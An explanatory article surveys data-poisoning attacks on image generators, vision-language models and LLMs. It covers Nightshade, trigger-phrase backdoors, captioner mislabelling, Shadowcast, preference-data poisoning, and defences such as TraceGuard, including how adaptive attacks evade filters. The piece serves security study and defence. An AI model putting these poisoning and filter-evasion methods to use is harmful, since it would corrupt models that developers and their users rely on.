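| Attack | Model | Poisoned samples per concept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | Trained from scratch | 500 | 77% |
| Plain mislabelling | Trained from scratch | 1,000 | 92% |
| Plain mislabelling | Updated | 750 | 85% |
| Plain mislabelling | Updated | 1,000 | Over 90% |
| Nightshade | Both kinds | 50 | 70–80% |
| Nightshade | Both kinds | 200 | Over 84% |

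Clean models already failed this check up to 8% of the time. The attacks generally looked more successful in the ratings of 185 people than in the classifier's results. Many of the pictures that still counted as correct were poor, such as one of a dog with six legs.

Most of these tests assume that the attacker has a clean copy of the target model. When Shan and colleagues prepared 200 images on one of the four models and used them against another, the success rate was 72% to 90%. An attacker could therefore prepare images on a public model and expect them to work on others.

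The damage also spreads to related words, which Shan and colleagues call bleed-through. Poisoning "dog" spoils pictures of puppies and huskies, so users can't avoid it by rewording their request. With 100 samples, the attack worked on the most closely related concepts 76% of the time and on unrelated ones 5% of the time, which is no worse than a clean model. Bleed-through can also reach more loosely related concepts. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled pictures of dragons and imitations of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan.

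Later training on clean data removes the effect only slowly. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples, then trained it on another 200,000 clean pairs, and the attack still worked 84% of the time.

When they poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 samples each, the model's pictures became worse than those of a generator from 2017, even for words they had not targeted. This is their most dramatic result, but it needs more caution because it took 25,000 poisoned samples. If the update also contained 100,000 clean pairs, as in the main experiments, a fifth of the training data was poisoned.

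The small size of the updates also makes the single-word attacks look more effective. A noun that appears in 0.04% of captions would turn up about 40 times in 100,000 random pairs, so 100 poisoned samples outnumber the clean ones. The three existing models had already learned each concept from about 986,000 images on average, but earlier training seems to protect a model much less than clean data in the current round. The results are therefore most worrying for developers who update a model on a small set of new web images.

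### Does the share or the number of poisoned samples matter?

If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data, a developer can dilute the poison by collecting more clean images, and a few hundred poisoned images can't hurt a model trained on billions. If it depends on the number of poisoned images, a larger dataset gives no protection. It may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to pick up the attacker's images.

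The best evidence for the absolute number of poisoned samples comes from text models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), using proportionally more text for larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

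The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the effect was similar. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution, so the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. The backdoor's success still depended on the number of poisoned documents.

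Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors and didn't test images. They also didn't check whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

A more recent theoretical study can look like a rebuttal, because its title speaks of "regime-dependent" exponents, but it answers a different question. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much worse a language model becomes at predicting ordinary text when a share ε of its training data is corrupt. In their experiments the loss of quality, Δ, roughly followed

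Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. They then derived a for a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the information. If q describes how quickly extreme examples thin out, a is q/(q + 2) when the amount of data grows in step with the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/q when data are far more plentiful than parameters. For q = 3, doubling the poisoned share increases the damage by about 50% in the first case and by about 150% in the second. These are the two regimes. The theory describes general damage from fairly large amounts of poison, not the success of a targeted attack or a backdoor, so it leaves the dispute over share and number open.

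The evidence for image models is older, smaller and mixed. Carlini and Terzis varied the size of CLIP's training set while keeping the number of patched images fixed. With 300 patched images, the backdoor was equally strong whether the set had 50,000 pairs or three million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, the backdoor kept its strength up to a million pairs and weakened at two and three million. The absolute number of poisoned images mattered most, but when there were few, adding clean data still weakened the backdoor.

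In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned CLIP's training data through the captions. They kept the poisoned share fixed and enlarged the dataset, so the number of poisoned samples grew with it. The attack's success rate rose quickly and then levelled off. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the absolute number matters, because the rate should have stayed the same if only the share mattered. However, a larger dataset also means more model updates during training, which could have helped the attack by itself.

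The success rate of targeted attacks on a single picture fits the poisoned share of the dataset better than the number of poisoned samples. Three poisoned pairs in three million worked 40% of the time for Carlini and Terzis, but 15 in 15 million worked only 20% of the time. Carlini and colleagues later swapped 1,000 images per target in LAION-400M, and six out of ten attacks succeeded. The poisoned share was between 0.0001% and 0.00025% in all three experiments. They used different data and captions, so the comparison is loose, but if the number alone mattered, 15 samples should have done better than three.

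Shan and colleagues found the clearest dependence on clean data. They added more and more clean images of a concept to their from-scratch training set, from 5,000 to 100,000, and measured how many Nightshade samples they needed for a 90% success rate. The number rose in a straight line, at about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. Applied to LAION-Aesthetics, this rule gives the following estimates:

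| Word | Captions with the word | Captions with it or related words | Related images | Nightshade samples needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,400 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% | 282,000 | 5,600 |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| sculpture | 0.032% | 0.98% | 5.9 million | 118,000 |
| night | 0.22% | 1.69% | 10.1 million | 203,000 |

Only "alien" lies within the range that Shan and colleagues tested, and they used a small model, so the other rows are extrapolations. Those rows still suggest that the often-quoted figure of 100 images doesn't apply to a model trained from scratch on hundreds of millions of pictures. If one published image in 20 survived, an attacker would have to publish about 250,000 images to attack "dragon".

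The results are consistent with each other if poisoned samples compete mainly with clean data on the same subject. A checkerboard patch or an odd trigger phrase almost never occurs in clean data, so enlarging the dataset adds little that counteracts the poison. The word "dog" occurs constantly, so every new clean picture of a dog weakens an attack on that word. A photograph chosen for a targeted attack also competes with clean pictures that resemble it. This explanation fits the published figures, but nobody seems to have tested it across all three kinds of attack.

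There also appears to be no published image experiment on the scale of the one by Souly and colleagues. The controlled comparison by Carlini and Terzis used at most three million pairs, about one two-thousandth of LAION-5B. Studies of VLMs don't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or their share, because raising the share in a given dataset also raises the number. *CBV* (2026) reports that a clean-label backdoor in LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, worked 60% of the time when 2% of the samples were poisoned and nearly 80% at 4%. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that performed poorly at 1% became reliable at about 5%.

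Until someone runs the larger experiment, the cautious assumption for a developer is that a few hundred samples can plant a backdoor in a dataset of any size, but that corrupting a common word takes more poisoned samples when there are more clean pictures of its subject.

### Why artists poison their own images

Artists who don't want AI companies to train on their work are the best-known group deliberately publishing poisoned images. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Nightshade as an app for Windows and Mac and counted 250,000 downloads in the first five days. They also report talks with several creative-industry companies that want to use it on their own material.

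Artists have few other ways to refuse the use of their work for training. They can join an opt-out list or add instructions to their site's robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, but nothing forces a crawler to obey. Larger companies have promised to comply, but smaller ones have little reason to, and artists can't reliably check whether either does. Lawsuits and regulation move slowly. Nightshade is meant to make ignoring these requests expensive, because a developer can't easily remove what a model has learned from poisoned images and may have to go back to an older version. Shan and colleagues hope that developers will then choose to license images instead. They add that artists benefit even if developers learn to recognise and discard the poisoned images, since the work then stays out of the training set.

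Glaze, by contrast, protects one artist's style from someone who fine-tunes a model on 10 or 20 of that artist's pictures. A single Nightshade image offers no comparable protection, because its effect depends on many others that poison the same word. Shan and colleagues therefore suggest that owners coordinate. For example, Disney might poison its pictures of Cinderella and agree with other studios on a shared target for "mermaid".

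Developers can object that the poison harms whoever trains on it, including those who respect artists' wishes. A crawler that obeys robots.txt files will skip the artist's site but may still collect a copy that a fan posted elsewhere. The model's users then get worse images, and bleed-through extends the damage to prompts with words that nobody targeted. People disagree about whether developers may train on public images without permission, and those who believe they may will regard Nightshade as sabotage. People with worse motives could also use the method. For example, a company could use it to spoil a generator's pictures of a rival's product.

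Poisoned images might also mislead systems unrelated to art generation, such as those that describe images for blind people. The experiments are somewhat reassuring, since the captioning model that Shan and colleagues tested still tended to name the right subject.

The deterrent that some hope for and the damage that others fear both depend on Nightshade working outside the laboratory, and nobody has publicly shown that it has harmed a deployed model. Shan and colleagues poisoned only models they had trained or updated themselves. We can't tell from the download figure how many people used the app, how many images they published or which words they targeted. If 100,000 poisoned images were spread evenly over 1,000 concepts, each concept would get 100, minus any that crawlers missed or filters removed.

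No cases are known, but some may have gone unreported, since a company that found its new model drawing cats when asked for dogs could discard it and say nothing. Nightshade's effect so far is also limited because many open models rely on LAION-5B, a list of image addresses released in 2022, before the tool existed. Newly published images can't enter that list, but artists whose own websites are already on it could replace the files at the listed addresses with poisoned versions. Anyone who later downloaded the dataset without checking the hashes would then receive the poisoned files.

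## Poisoning captions, fine-tuning data and preference data

Many developers now replace alt-text with new captions written by a captioning model. If an attacker pairs a picture of a statue with false alt-text about a cat, the model describes a statue, and the poisoned pair becomes a correct training example.

Clean-label poison such as Nightshade survives this step. An attacker can also go after the captioner and make it write the false caption itself.

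### Making the captioner write the false caption

Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues test this second approach in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (2025). Using feature matching, the attacker perturbs a photograph of a statue until the captioner's own image encoder gives it features close to those of a photograph of a cat. People still see a statue, but the captioner writes a detailed caption about a cat. The trainer then stores the statue with that caption, which makes the pair dirty-label poison, mislabelled by the trainer's own software.

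To find out how many developers this could affect, Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 image generators released between October 2022 and October 2024. Three (SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX) have no public account of their training data. Of the other ten, nine use images from the internet, and all eight released since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in August 2023 use a captioner. OpenAI and Google used their own captioners, while the other developers used public ones. An attacker can therefore often get the captioner's weights, and one popular captioner may caption training images for several generators.

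Wu and colleagues attacked three open captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the caption named the false subject, left out the real one and matched a picture of the false subject better than it matched the original. The success rate was 71–73% on pictures from LAION-Aesthetics and 89–93% on Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection of high-resolution photographs. They suspect that detailed photographs leave more room to hide a perturbation than pictures of single objects on a white background. Asking the captioner for a longer, shorter or more cautious description made almost no difference.

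### How much poison the generators needed

Generators were then trained on the false captions. Each test targeted 25 everyday words at once and used only pictures that had already fooled the captioner. An attack on a word counted as successful when a CLIP classifier did not recognise the requested subject in the generated picture. The classifier also fails to recognise the subject about 9% of the time when the pictures come from a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1.

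| Model | Training | Poisoned samples per word | Poisoned share of all samples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Updated on 12,500 pairs | 125 | 25% | 95% |
| SDXL | Updated on 12,500 pairs | 125 | 25% | 94% |
| FLUX | Updated on 12,500 pairs | 125 | 25% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | From scratch on about 500,000 pairs | 500 | 2.5% | 97% |

Smaller doses also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with a success rate of 58% at 25 samples per word and 82% at 50. Wu and colleagues also say that perturbed pictures poison a model more strongly than unaltered pictures with false captions. The figures were 95% and 85% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but within a point of each other on SDXL and FLUX.

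Anyone who can publish pictures online could attempt this attack, but no outsider could supply a quarter of a company's training data. An attacker targeting a single word would need 125 of the 12,500 pairs, or 1%, which is more plausible when a developer updates a model on a small batch of new web images. As in the Nightshade tests, the update's small size favoured the attack, since it contained only 9,375 clean pairs across all subjects.

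### Commercial captioning services

Perturbations prepared on one open captioner fooled other captioners less than 1% of the time, so Wu and colleagues prepared new ones on eight CLIP-type encoders at once. These fooled LLaVA 73% of the time and BLIP-3 81%, but CogVLM only 19%, perhaps because CogVLM's encoder differs more from those eight. They also fooled the captioners that Microsoft and Google sell access to, which an attacker can't download, 42% and 45% of the time respectively.

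The attacker can raise these rates to nearly 100% by testing each picture on the service and publishing only those that work. After further training on such pictures and their captions, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to draw the requested subject 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The study's headline figure of "over 73%" refers to these failures, so it applies only to pictures that had passed the attacker's test.

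An attacker has to screen about 300 pictures to get 125 that work. At five queries per picture and the prices Wu and colleagues list, this costs about $1 at Microsoft or $2 at Google. Five queries are also too few to alert detectors designed for attacks that send thousands of similar images. The tests covered only the four pairs of subjects that had been easiest to attack, so a typical subject may be harder. The researchers informed both companies, and Microsoft replied that it saw no security impact.

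### Defences against false captions

A trainer can try to destroy the perturbation before the captioner processes the picture, or look for bad picture-caption pairs afterwards. Wu and colleagues tested both approaches with CogVLM and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then redesigned the attack to evade the two defences that had worked best, JPEG compression and a filter that compares each picture with its caption. This adaptive attack adds two aims to the original one: the features must still match after simulated JPEG compression, and the perturbed picture must have high CLIP similarity to the false caption.

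| Defence | Poison that survives, original attack | Poison that survives, adaptive attack | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression before captioning | 0% | 89% | Caption quality not measured |
| Blurring before captioning | 11% | 42% | Caption quality not measured |
| Adding random noise before captioning | 26% | 63% | Caption quality not measured |
| Removing low-quality pictures | 94% | Not tested | 5% of clean pairs |
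| Removing low-quality captions | 99% | Not tested | 5% of clean pairs |
| Removing pairs the generator finds hard to learn | 55% | Not tested | 5% of clean pairs |
| Removing pairs with a poor CLIP match | 0% | 94% | 5% of clean pairs |
| DiffPure, a purification method | Not tested | 1.7% | CLIP match of captions falls from 0.31 to 0.24 |
| Three captioners, keeping the best CLIP match | Not tested | 99% | No clear harm to a clean model |
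| Three captioners, choosing partly at random | Not tested | 38% | Not reported separately |

The CLIP filter detects the original attack perfectly because the attack leaves an obvious mismatch between a picture of a statue and a caption about a cat. It fails once the attacker optimises for the score the filter uses. That optimisation also usually gives the false caption the highest score, so choosing the best-scoring of three captions makes the poisoning worse. Choosing partly at random, as the developers of Nvidia's SANA generator do, removed most of the poison, but the remaining 38% still spoiled 60% of the requested pictures.

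The pictures that Wu and colleagues prepared on eight surrogate encoders, without designing them to beat any defence, did about as well as those made with full knowledge of the defence. Between 70% and 83% still produced false captions after compression, blurring or noise, and the CLIP filter caught only 13%. The surrogates were themselves CLIP-type models, so it is not surprising that another CLIP model scored these pictures highly. Keeping the exact filter secret would probably not help much.

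Only DiffPure remained effective, but it also changes clean pictures, and their captions become so much worse that over a quarter of the dataset scores below 0.2, a common threshold for discarding image-caption pairs. An image generator trained on these captions left the birds out of a picture of two birds and added an extra person to a conversation between two. Purifying 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one graphics card. At that speed, purifying LAION-5B would take more than 8,000 years on a single card. The purifier was made for ImageNet pictures, so a newer or better-matched one might do less damage.

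People can still see that a statue isn't a cat, so a simpler check is to have someone review a random sample of image-caption pairs. Nobody can review millions of captions, as Wu and colleagues point out, but if one pair in 1,000 is poisoned, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. The reviewer might take a single false caption for an ordinary mistake, so it is worth captioning the same picture with a different captioner and looking for other pictures with the same kind of error.

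### One pattern for every picture

Wu and colleagues had to calculate a separate perturbation for each picture. *CaptionFool* describes a universal attack, in which one pattern works on almost any picture. It targets BLIP, a captioning model that divides pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called patches. The attack finds the patches that most influence how BLIP processes a batch of sample pictures and fills them with a shared pattern. It then adjusts the pattern until BLIP produces the caption the attacker wants, such as "a picture of a balloon".

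With seven patches out of 577, the attack's success rate on 50 new pictures per word averaged 94% for harmless words, 96% for insults and 95% for offensive slang. With three patches, the averages fell to between 46% and 61%. (BLIP's pictures are 384 pixels square, which makes 576 patches, so the count of 577 seems to include an extra token that stands for the whole picture.)

The attack changes only about 1.2% of the picture, but by more than the usual perturbation budget allows, so the altered squares can look like patches of noise. An attacker can paste the same pattern onto thousands of pictures with very little computing, but a defender who finds it once can search for it in other pictures. *CaptionFool* covers only BLIP, a model from 2022, and assumes access to its weights. It doesn't train a generator on the false captions. It shows how easily someone with a copy of the captioner could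 mass-produce false captions, but gives no poison share or number of poisoned samples to compare with other attacks.

### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Developers often adapt a general model to a task by fine-tuning it on a few thousand to a few hundred thousand examples. Fifty poisoned pictures make up 1% of a 5,000-example fine-tuning set, compared with one in 117 million of LAION-5B's entries.

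Shadowcast (Xu et al., 2024) poisons the captioned images that developers use to fine-tune VLMs, and it can work with as few as 50 poisoned samples. To make a model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden, the attacker takes photographs of Biden with accurate captions and alters the images so that their features move closer to those of Trump photographs. The model then learns to link Trump-like features with Biden's name. Another version teaches the model to associate junk food with the language of healthy eating, so it gives bad advice in fluent, plausible prose. Neither version needs a trigger, so users encounter the errors when they upload ordinary photographs.

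An outsider could plant fifty samples if the developer collects fine-tuning data from the open web or accepts contributions. If the developer writes its own fine-tuning data, the realistic attackers are its employees and contractors, because people who rate a chatbot's answers usually can't add image-text pairs to its training set.

Silent Branding, an attack published in 2025, makes an image generator add a logo to its pictures without using a trigger or false captions. The attacker edits the logo into many ordinary pictures where it fits the scene, such as on a mug or a T-shirt. A generator fine-tuned on these pictures learns to add the logo to new ones, even when the prompt doesn't mention the brand. A captioner offers little protection because it can describe a mug accurately without mentioning a small logo, and comparing the pictures with their captions reveals no contradiction.

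This attack depends on repetition, so it best suits someone who uploads a complete fine-tuning dataset to a public hub and can poison any share of its pictures. Someone who only posts branded photographs online would find it much harder to make them a noticeable share of a large collection. Reviewers can catch the attack by looking at many pictures side by side, because a logo that seems natural in a single picture looks odd when it keeps recurring.

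Backdoors usually need a larger share of the training data. CBV, the clean-label backdoor for LLaVA-1.5, uses pictures generated by a diffusion model with the trigger built in. It poisons 2% of the data, which would be 10,000 pictures in a fine-tuning set of 500,000 examples. An outsider has little chance of getting that many into a company's data, but the uploader of a public dataset could easily include them.

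### Preference data with correct answers

After fine-tuning, many developers adjust a model with preference data. For a VLM, an example consists of a picture, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A common way to learn from such examples is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reduces

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) ] )

Here π(y⁺) is the probability that the model gives the preferred answer, and π₀(y⁺) is that probability before this training began. The terms with y⁻ are the same probabilities for the rejected answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was and the rejected one less likely.

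An attacker could simply swap the two answers, but a reviewer might notice. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, leave every answer and preference correct and change only the pictures. Suppose the attacker wants a model to call red traffic lights green. Each poisoned example shows a green light, asks for its colour, prefers "green" and rejects "red". The attacker then perturbs the photograph, by at most 8 steps per colour value, to maximise

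cos( g_poison, g_target )

Each g is a long list with one number for each weight the attack considers. The first describes how training on the poisoned example would change the weights, and the second describes the change that would make the model prefer "green" for photographs of red lights. When they point in similar directions, training on a correct example of a green light also makes the model more likely to call red lights green. The attacker keeps the examples with the strongest predicted effect.

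Jian and Yang tested the attack on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open VLM, using 200 new and unaltered photographs per task:

| False answer | Poison added, relative to clean pairs | Success rate | Without poison | With swapped answers instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red traffic light called green | 2% | 98.0% | 1.0% | 98.5% |
| Donald Trump called Joe Biden | 2% | 79.8% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Red car called blue | 5% | 66.5% | 0.5% | 64.0% |

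The perturbed pictures did about as much harm as openly false preferences, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The method behind Shadowcast, which moves the pictures' features towards those of the target, succeeded only 2% to 13% of the time. Results from ordinary fine-tuning may therefore not hold for preference training.

The clean dataset had 12,283 pairs, so 2% means about 246 poisoned pairs and 5% about 614. The attacker can make several pairs from one photograph and needed fewer than 280 photographs per task. A contractor who supplies labelled examples could provide that many, and so could someone who uploads a preference dataset that a developer mixes with others. A user who rates answers has less control, because the service normally decides which answers to show. For a company with a million pairs of its own, 2% would be 20,000, which only an insider or a major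 supplier could add.

The attacker also needs the weights of the model that the victim starts from. Getting them is realistic for open models, but the victim might start from a different model than the one the attacker used. When Jian and Yang used pictures prepared on Qwen3-VL-2B to poison three other models, the success rate ranged from 12.5% to 59%.

JPEG compression largely stopped the attack on car colours but not the other two. Random cropping and resizing didn't reliably stop the poisoning either, and with 3% poison the Biden attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. The best of three filters that look for unusual picture features found 13% of the poison when it removed 10% of the data, barely more than random deletion would. The evidence that human reviewers would miss the poison is weaker, because Jian and Yang used similarity scores and an AI judge, not people, to check that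 the pictures kept their meaning.

### Rewarding an image generator for the wrong thing

For image generators, preference data usually consists of a prompt and two pictures, one of which people like better. Some developers train the generator directly on these pairs with DPO. Others first train a reward model to score the preferred picture higher. The generator then produces several pictures for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely.

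*The Alignment Illusion* found no generator before May 2025 whose developers reported using preference training, but all five with public technical reports since August 2025 include it. Its attack, BadReward, makes a generator add something unrequested whenever an ordinary word appears in the prompt. To fill pictures of fruit with strawberries, for example, the attacker:

1. makes a good picture of fruit without strawberries, a picture with strawberries and a poor picture of fruit;
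2. perturbs the good picture so that its features, in the encoder that the reward model uses, come close to those of the strawberry picture;
3. submits the perturbed picture and the poor one for people to compare.

People choose the perturbed picture because it looks better. The reward model learns to score strawberry-like features highly when the prompt mentions fruit, and each round of training pushes the generator further towards strawberries. DPO has no separate reward model, so the attacker targets the generator's own image encoder.

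The experiments added about 900 poisoned comparisons for a single word, equal to 2% of a public dataset of 44,900 comparisons. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, trained with a reward model, the share of fruit pictures with strawberries rose from 6% to 90%. The share of traffic accident pictures with blood rose from 5% to 93%, and the share of CEOs drawn bald rose from 9% to 65%. An attempt to turn every cat into an anime drawing failed, reaching 2%. A reward can only reinforce what a generator already draws occasionally, and the clean model had not drawn a single anime cat in 256 attempts.

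In a small blind test with 120 pairs, annotators preferred the perturbed picture in 92% and flagged 1% as abnormal. This supports the assumption that honest annotators would express the preferences the attacker wants. Six statistical detectors did little better than the annotators at finding the poison. The best found 24% of it at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, and this may be partly because the poisoned pictures came from a different source than the clean ones.

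Filtering the finished generator's output helps only if the filter is designed to detect the unwanted content. One safety filter reduced the share of accident pictures showing blood from 62% to 4%, but it rejected three quarters of all the accident pictures. Neither of the two filters tested had much effect on pictures of bald CEOs or strawberries, which are harmless in themselves.

The attack's weakest assumption is that an outsider can submit the pictures. *The Alignment Illusion* treats the attacker as a contributor to a crowdsourcing project and acknowledges that this access is assumed. In the dataset used for its experiments, 19 image generators made the pictures and the crowd only judged them. A worker on such a project could vote dishonestly but couldn't insert a perturbed picture, and crowdsourcing platforms use questions with known answers to catch dishonest votes. A contractor who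 produces the pictures or someone who publishes a finished preference dataset could carry out the attack. A developer can mostly close this route by generating the pictures in-house and having outsiders only vote on them.

Clean preference training can also weaken earlier poison. *The Alignment Illusion* describes a copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 poisoned through fine-tuning to draw Donald Trump when a prompt mentioned a joker. Preference training with clean data and varied joker prompts gradually reduced the effect. This is a single demonstration, and its prompts contained the trigger word, which a developer unaware of the attack might never include.

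## Filtering poisoned images out of training data

Developers filter web data heavily, but mostly for quality. Poisoned images are harder to detect than low-quality ones, because a poisoned image can be sharp and accurately captioned. Quality filters still remove some poisoned images, and they usually run first because they need little compute.

### Source rules and duplicate removal

A source rule accepts or rejects an image based on where it came from. A developer might exclude domains that have changed owner, hold back new websites for a few months or limit how many images one domain can contribute. For images listed in a dataset with published hashes, a developer can also reject files that don't match their hashes.

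LAION-400M's 408 million images come from 5.6 million domains, an average of 73 per domain. If a developer took at most 100 from each, an attacker who needed 1,000 images would have to control at least ten domains. But the big photo-sharing sites each hold far more than 100 useful pictures. Exempting those sites from the cap keeps the pictures but also lets in images from anyone who opens an account there. Source rules like this cap don't depend on image content, so a well-hidden perturbation doesn't help an attacker get past them.

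Duplicate removal finds exact copies by their hashes and near copies by perceptual hashes or CLIP features. Developers use it to save computation, but it also works against attacks that repeat one picture, such as the 1,000 copies that Carlini and colleagues put under captions about apples. The tool has to compare only the pictures, because if it treats the same picture with two captions as two different examples, the attack still works. An attacker can also crop and recolour the copies until they no longer count as duplicates.

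Patch backdoors, Nightshade and Shadowcast use a different photograph for every sample, so a filter that looks for repeated photographs misses them. These conclusions come from how the attacks work, and nobody seems to have measured how much poison either kind of filter removes from a real dataset.

### Comparing pictures with captions

The CLIP similarity score measures whether a picture and its caption match, so it is good at catching dirty-label poison. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a CLIP filter against 19 attacks on image-text models. The filter caught 97% of the pictures with a checkerboard patch and false captions, and every sample in a targeted attack on one picture. It caught none of the Shadowcast samples, whose captions are accurate. On average across the 19 attacks, it caught 36.5% of the poison and removed 4.6% of the clean pairs.

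A more elaborate filter, VDC, uses a vision-language model to check whether each image matches its text. It caught 46.9% of the poisoned samples on average but discarded 23% of the clean data. Even if this check were perfect, it would miss clean-label poison, because those images match their text.

Attackers can also get dirty-label poison past a CLIP filter by optimising it to score well, as Wu and colleagues did in their captioner attacks.

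### Searching for outliers

A developer can compare each image-caption pair with the rest of the dataset. Suppose an attacker has altered a cat photograph so that its features are closer to those of a statue. The caption is still correct, but the photograph now sits among statues in feature space, where a "cat" caption is out of place.

Deep k-NN, a filter for classifier data, uses this idea directly. It finds the pictures nearest to each example and removes the example if its label differs from the most common label among them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, with 500 clean-label poisons made by altering existing pictures. Each attack aimed to make the model misread one chosen picture. Deep k-NN found between 19 and 219 of the 500 poisons, depending on the attack. The attacks still succeeded in at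 most 20% of trials, although some had always succeeded without a defence. Removing only some of the poisons can be enough when an attack needs most of them.

Other methods look for unusually dense or sparse regions. In tests by Li and colleagues, one such detector caught only 7.4% of the poison on average. They also measured how crowded the surroundings of poisoned pictures were in five attacks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pictures, this measure found 3–7% of the poison in four of the attacks, about as much as random selection would. It found 75% in the fifth, MP-Nav, which deliberately poisons similar pictures.

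A third group of methods trains a model on the suspect data first and then examines its internal features. Activation clustering splits each class into two clusters and discards the smaller one. In tests by Han and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of one clean-label backdoor, Narcissus, from 91% to 4%, but left three other attacks at 89% to 94%. FLARE, which uses features from all the model's layers, kept the success rates of all four attacks at 10% or below, but it removed so much useful data that the final classifier was right only 46% to 55% of the time, compared with about 95% without a defence.

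### TraceGuard

An attacker can make each poisoned sample look ordinary, but together the samples must reinforce the same false association in the model. TraceGuard therefore uses ready-made CLIP encoders to look for patterns across the dataset before training.

For each pair it calculates six features:

1. **Image-to-text support** is the average similarity between a pair's caption and the captions of the ten most similar pictures. For the cat among the statues, it is low.
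2. **Text-to-image support** is the same in reverse. It finds the ten most similar captions and compares their pictures with the pair's own.
3. **Neighbour disagreement** compares two routes through the dataset. One goes to similar pictures and from there to examples with similar captions, and the other takes these steps in the opposite order. For an ordinary pair, both tend to end among the same examples.
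4. **Support gap** measures how much closer a pair is to its neighbours in one medium than in the other.
5. **Phrase frequency** is the share of the dataset that contains the pair's most common phrase.
6. **Erasure gain** is the largest increase in image-to-text support that results from deleting one phrase from the caption. It can expose a trigger phrase that has nothing to do with the picture.

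TraceGuard forms five rankings from the features, because no single feature works against every attack and averaging them would hide a strong signal that appears in only one. For each pair, it counts how many rankings place that pair in their top 10%. It then picks the ranking whose top pairs most often rank highly in the others.

The next step sets how much to remove. TraceGuard tries cut-offs from 1% to 70% of the dataset and chooses the share p that maximises

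p · (c − 2)

where c is the average count among the pairs above the cut-off minus the average below it, and must be at least 1. Suppose the top 5% of pairs appear in four rankings on average, and the others in 0.3. Then c is 3.7 and the result is 0.05 × 1.7 = 0.085. If the top 10% average only 2.6, with the others still at 0.3, the result is 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03, so TraceGuard chooses 5%.

TraceGuard then revises this first selection. If many of the selected pairs share a phrase that is rare in the whole dataset, it considers removing every pair with that phrase, including those that ranked lower. If no phrase stands out, it looks for a sudden drop in the feature values near the top of a ranking. Of the sets that qualify, it removes the one with the largest c. This revision can matter more than the ranking. Against MP-Nav, the first selection contained 5% of the poisoned pairs and 20.1% of the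 clean pairs, while the final selection contained all of the poisoned pairs and 4.4% of the clean pairs.

Li and colleagues took most of their settings from the original attacks. Several used 100,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions 3M. The table gives the share of poison that each filter found:

| Attack | CLIP score | VDC | Neighbourhood density | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch with false captions | 97% | 98% | 5% | 100% |
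| One picture with many false captions | 100% | 32% | 0% | 100% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 94% | 94% | 0% | 91% |
| BadCLIP++, a backdoor made to look natural | 26% | 90% | 6% | 100% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 14% | 50% | 100% |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| CBV | 8% | 8% | 13% | 90% |
| Average over all 19 attacks | 36.5% | 46.9% | 7.4% | 98.4% |
| Clean pairs lost, average | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

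When models were trained on the filtered data, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 cases. It succeeded at most 10% of the time in 17 cases, although one of those 17, an attack on image encoders, had succeeded only 0.02% of the time before any filtering.

ToxicTextCLIP shows that the share of poison a filter finds can be a misleading measure of how well it protects a model. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93% to 94%. In a separate run, Li and colleagues removed only the poison TraceGuard had detected and kept all the clean data, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Removing the remaining poison as well reduced this to 1.6%.

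### Where TraceGuard fails

Li and colleagues also redesigned three attacks to evade TraceGuard, assuming the attacker knows exactly how it works. TraceGuard still found all the BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav poison when the attacker spread the target text over two to eight phrasings. In one test, perturbing the images as well reduced detection of BadCLIP++ samples to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate with no defence in place from 87% to 8%.

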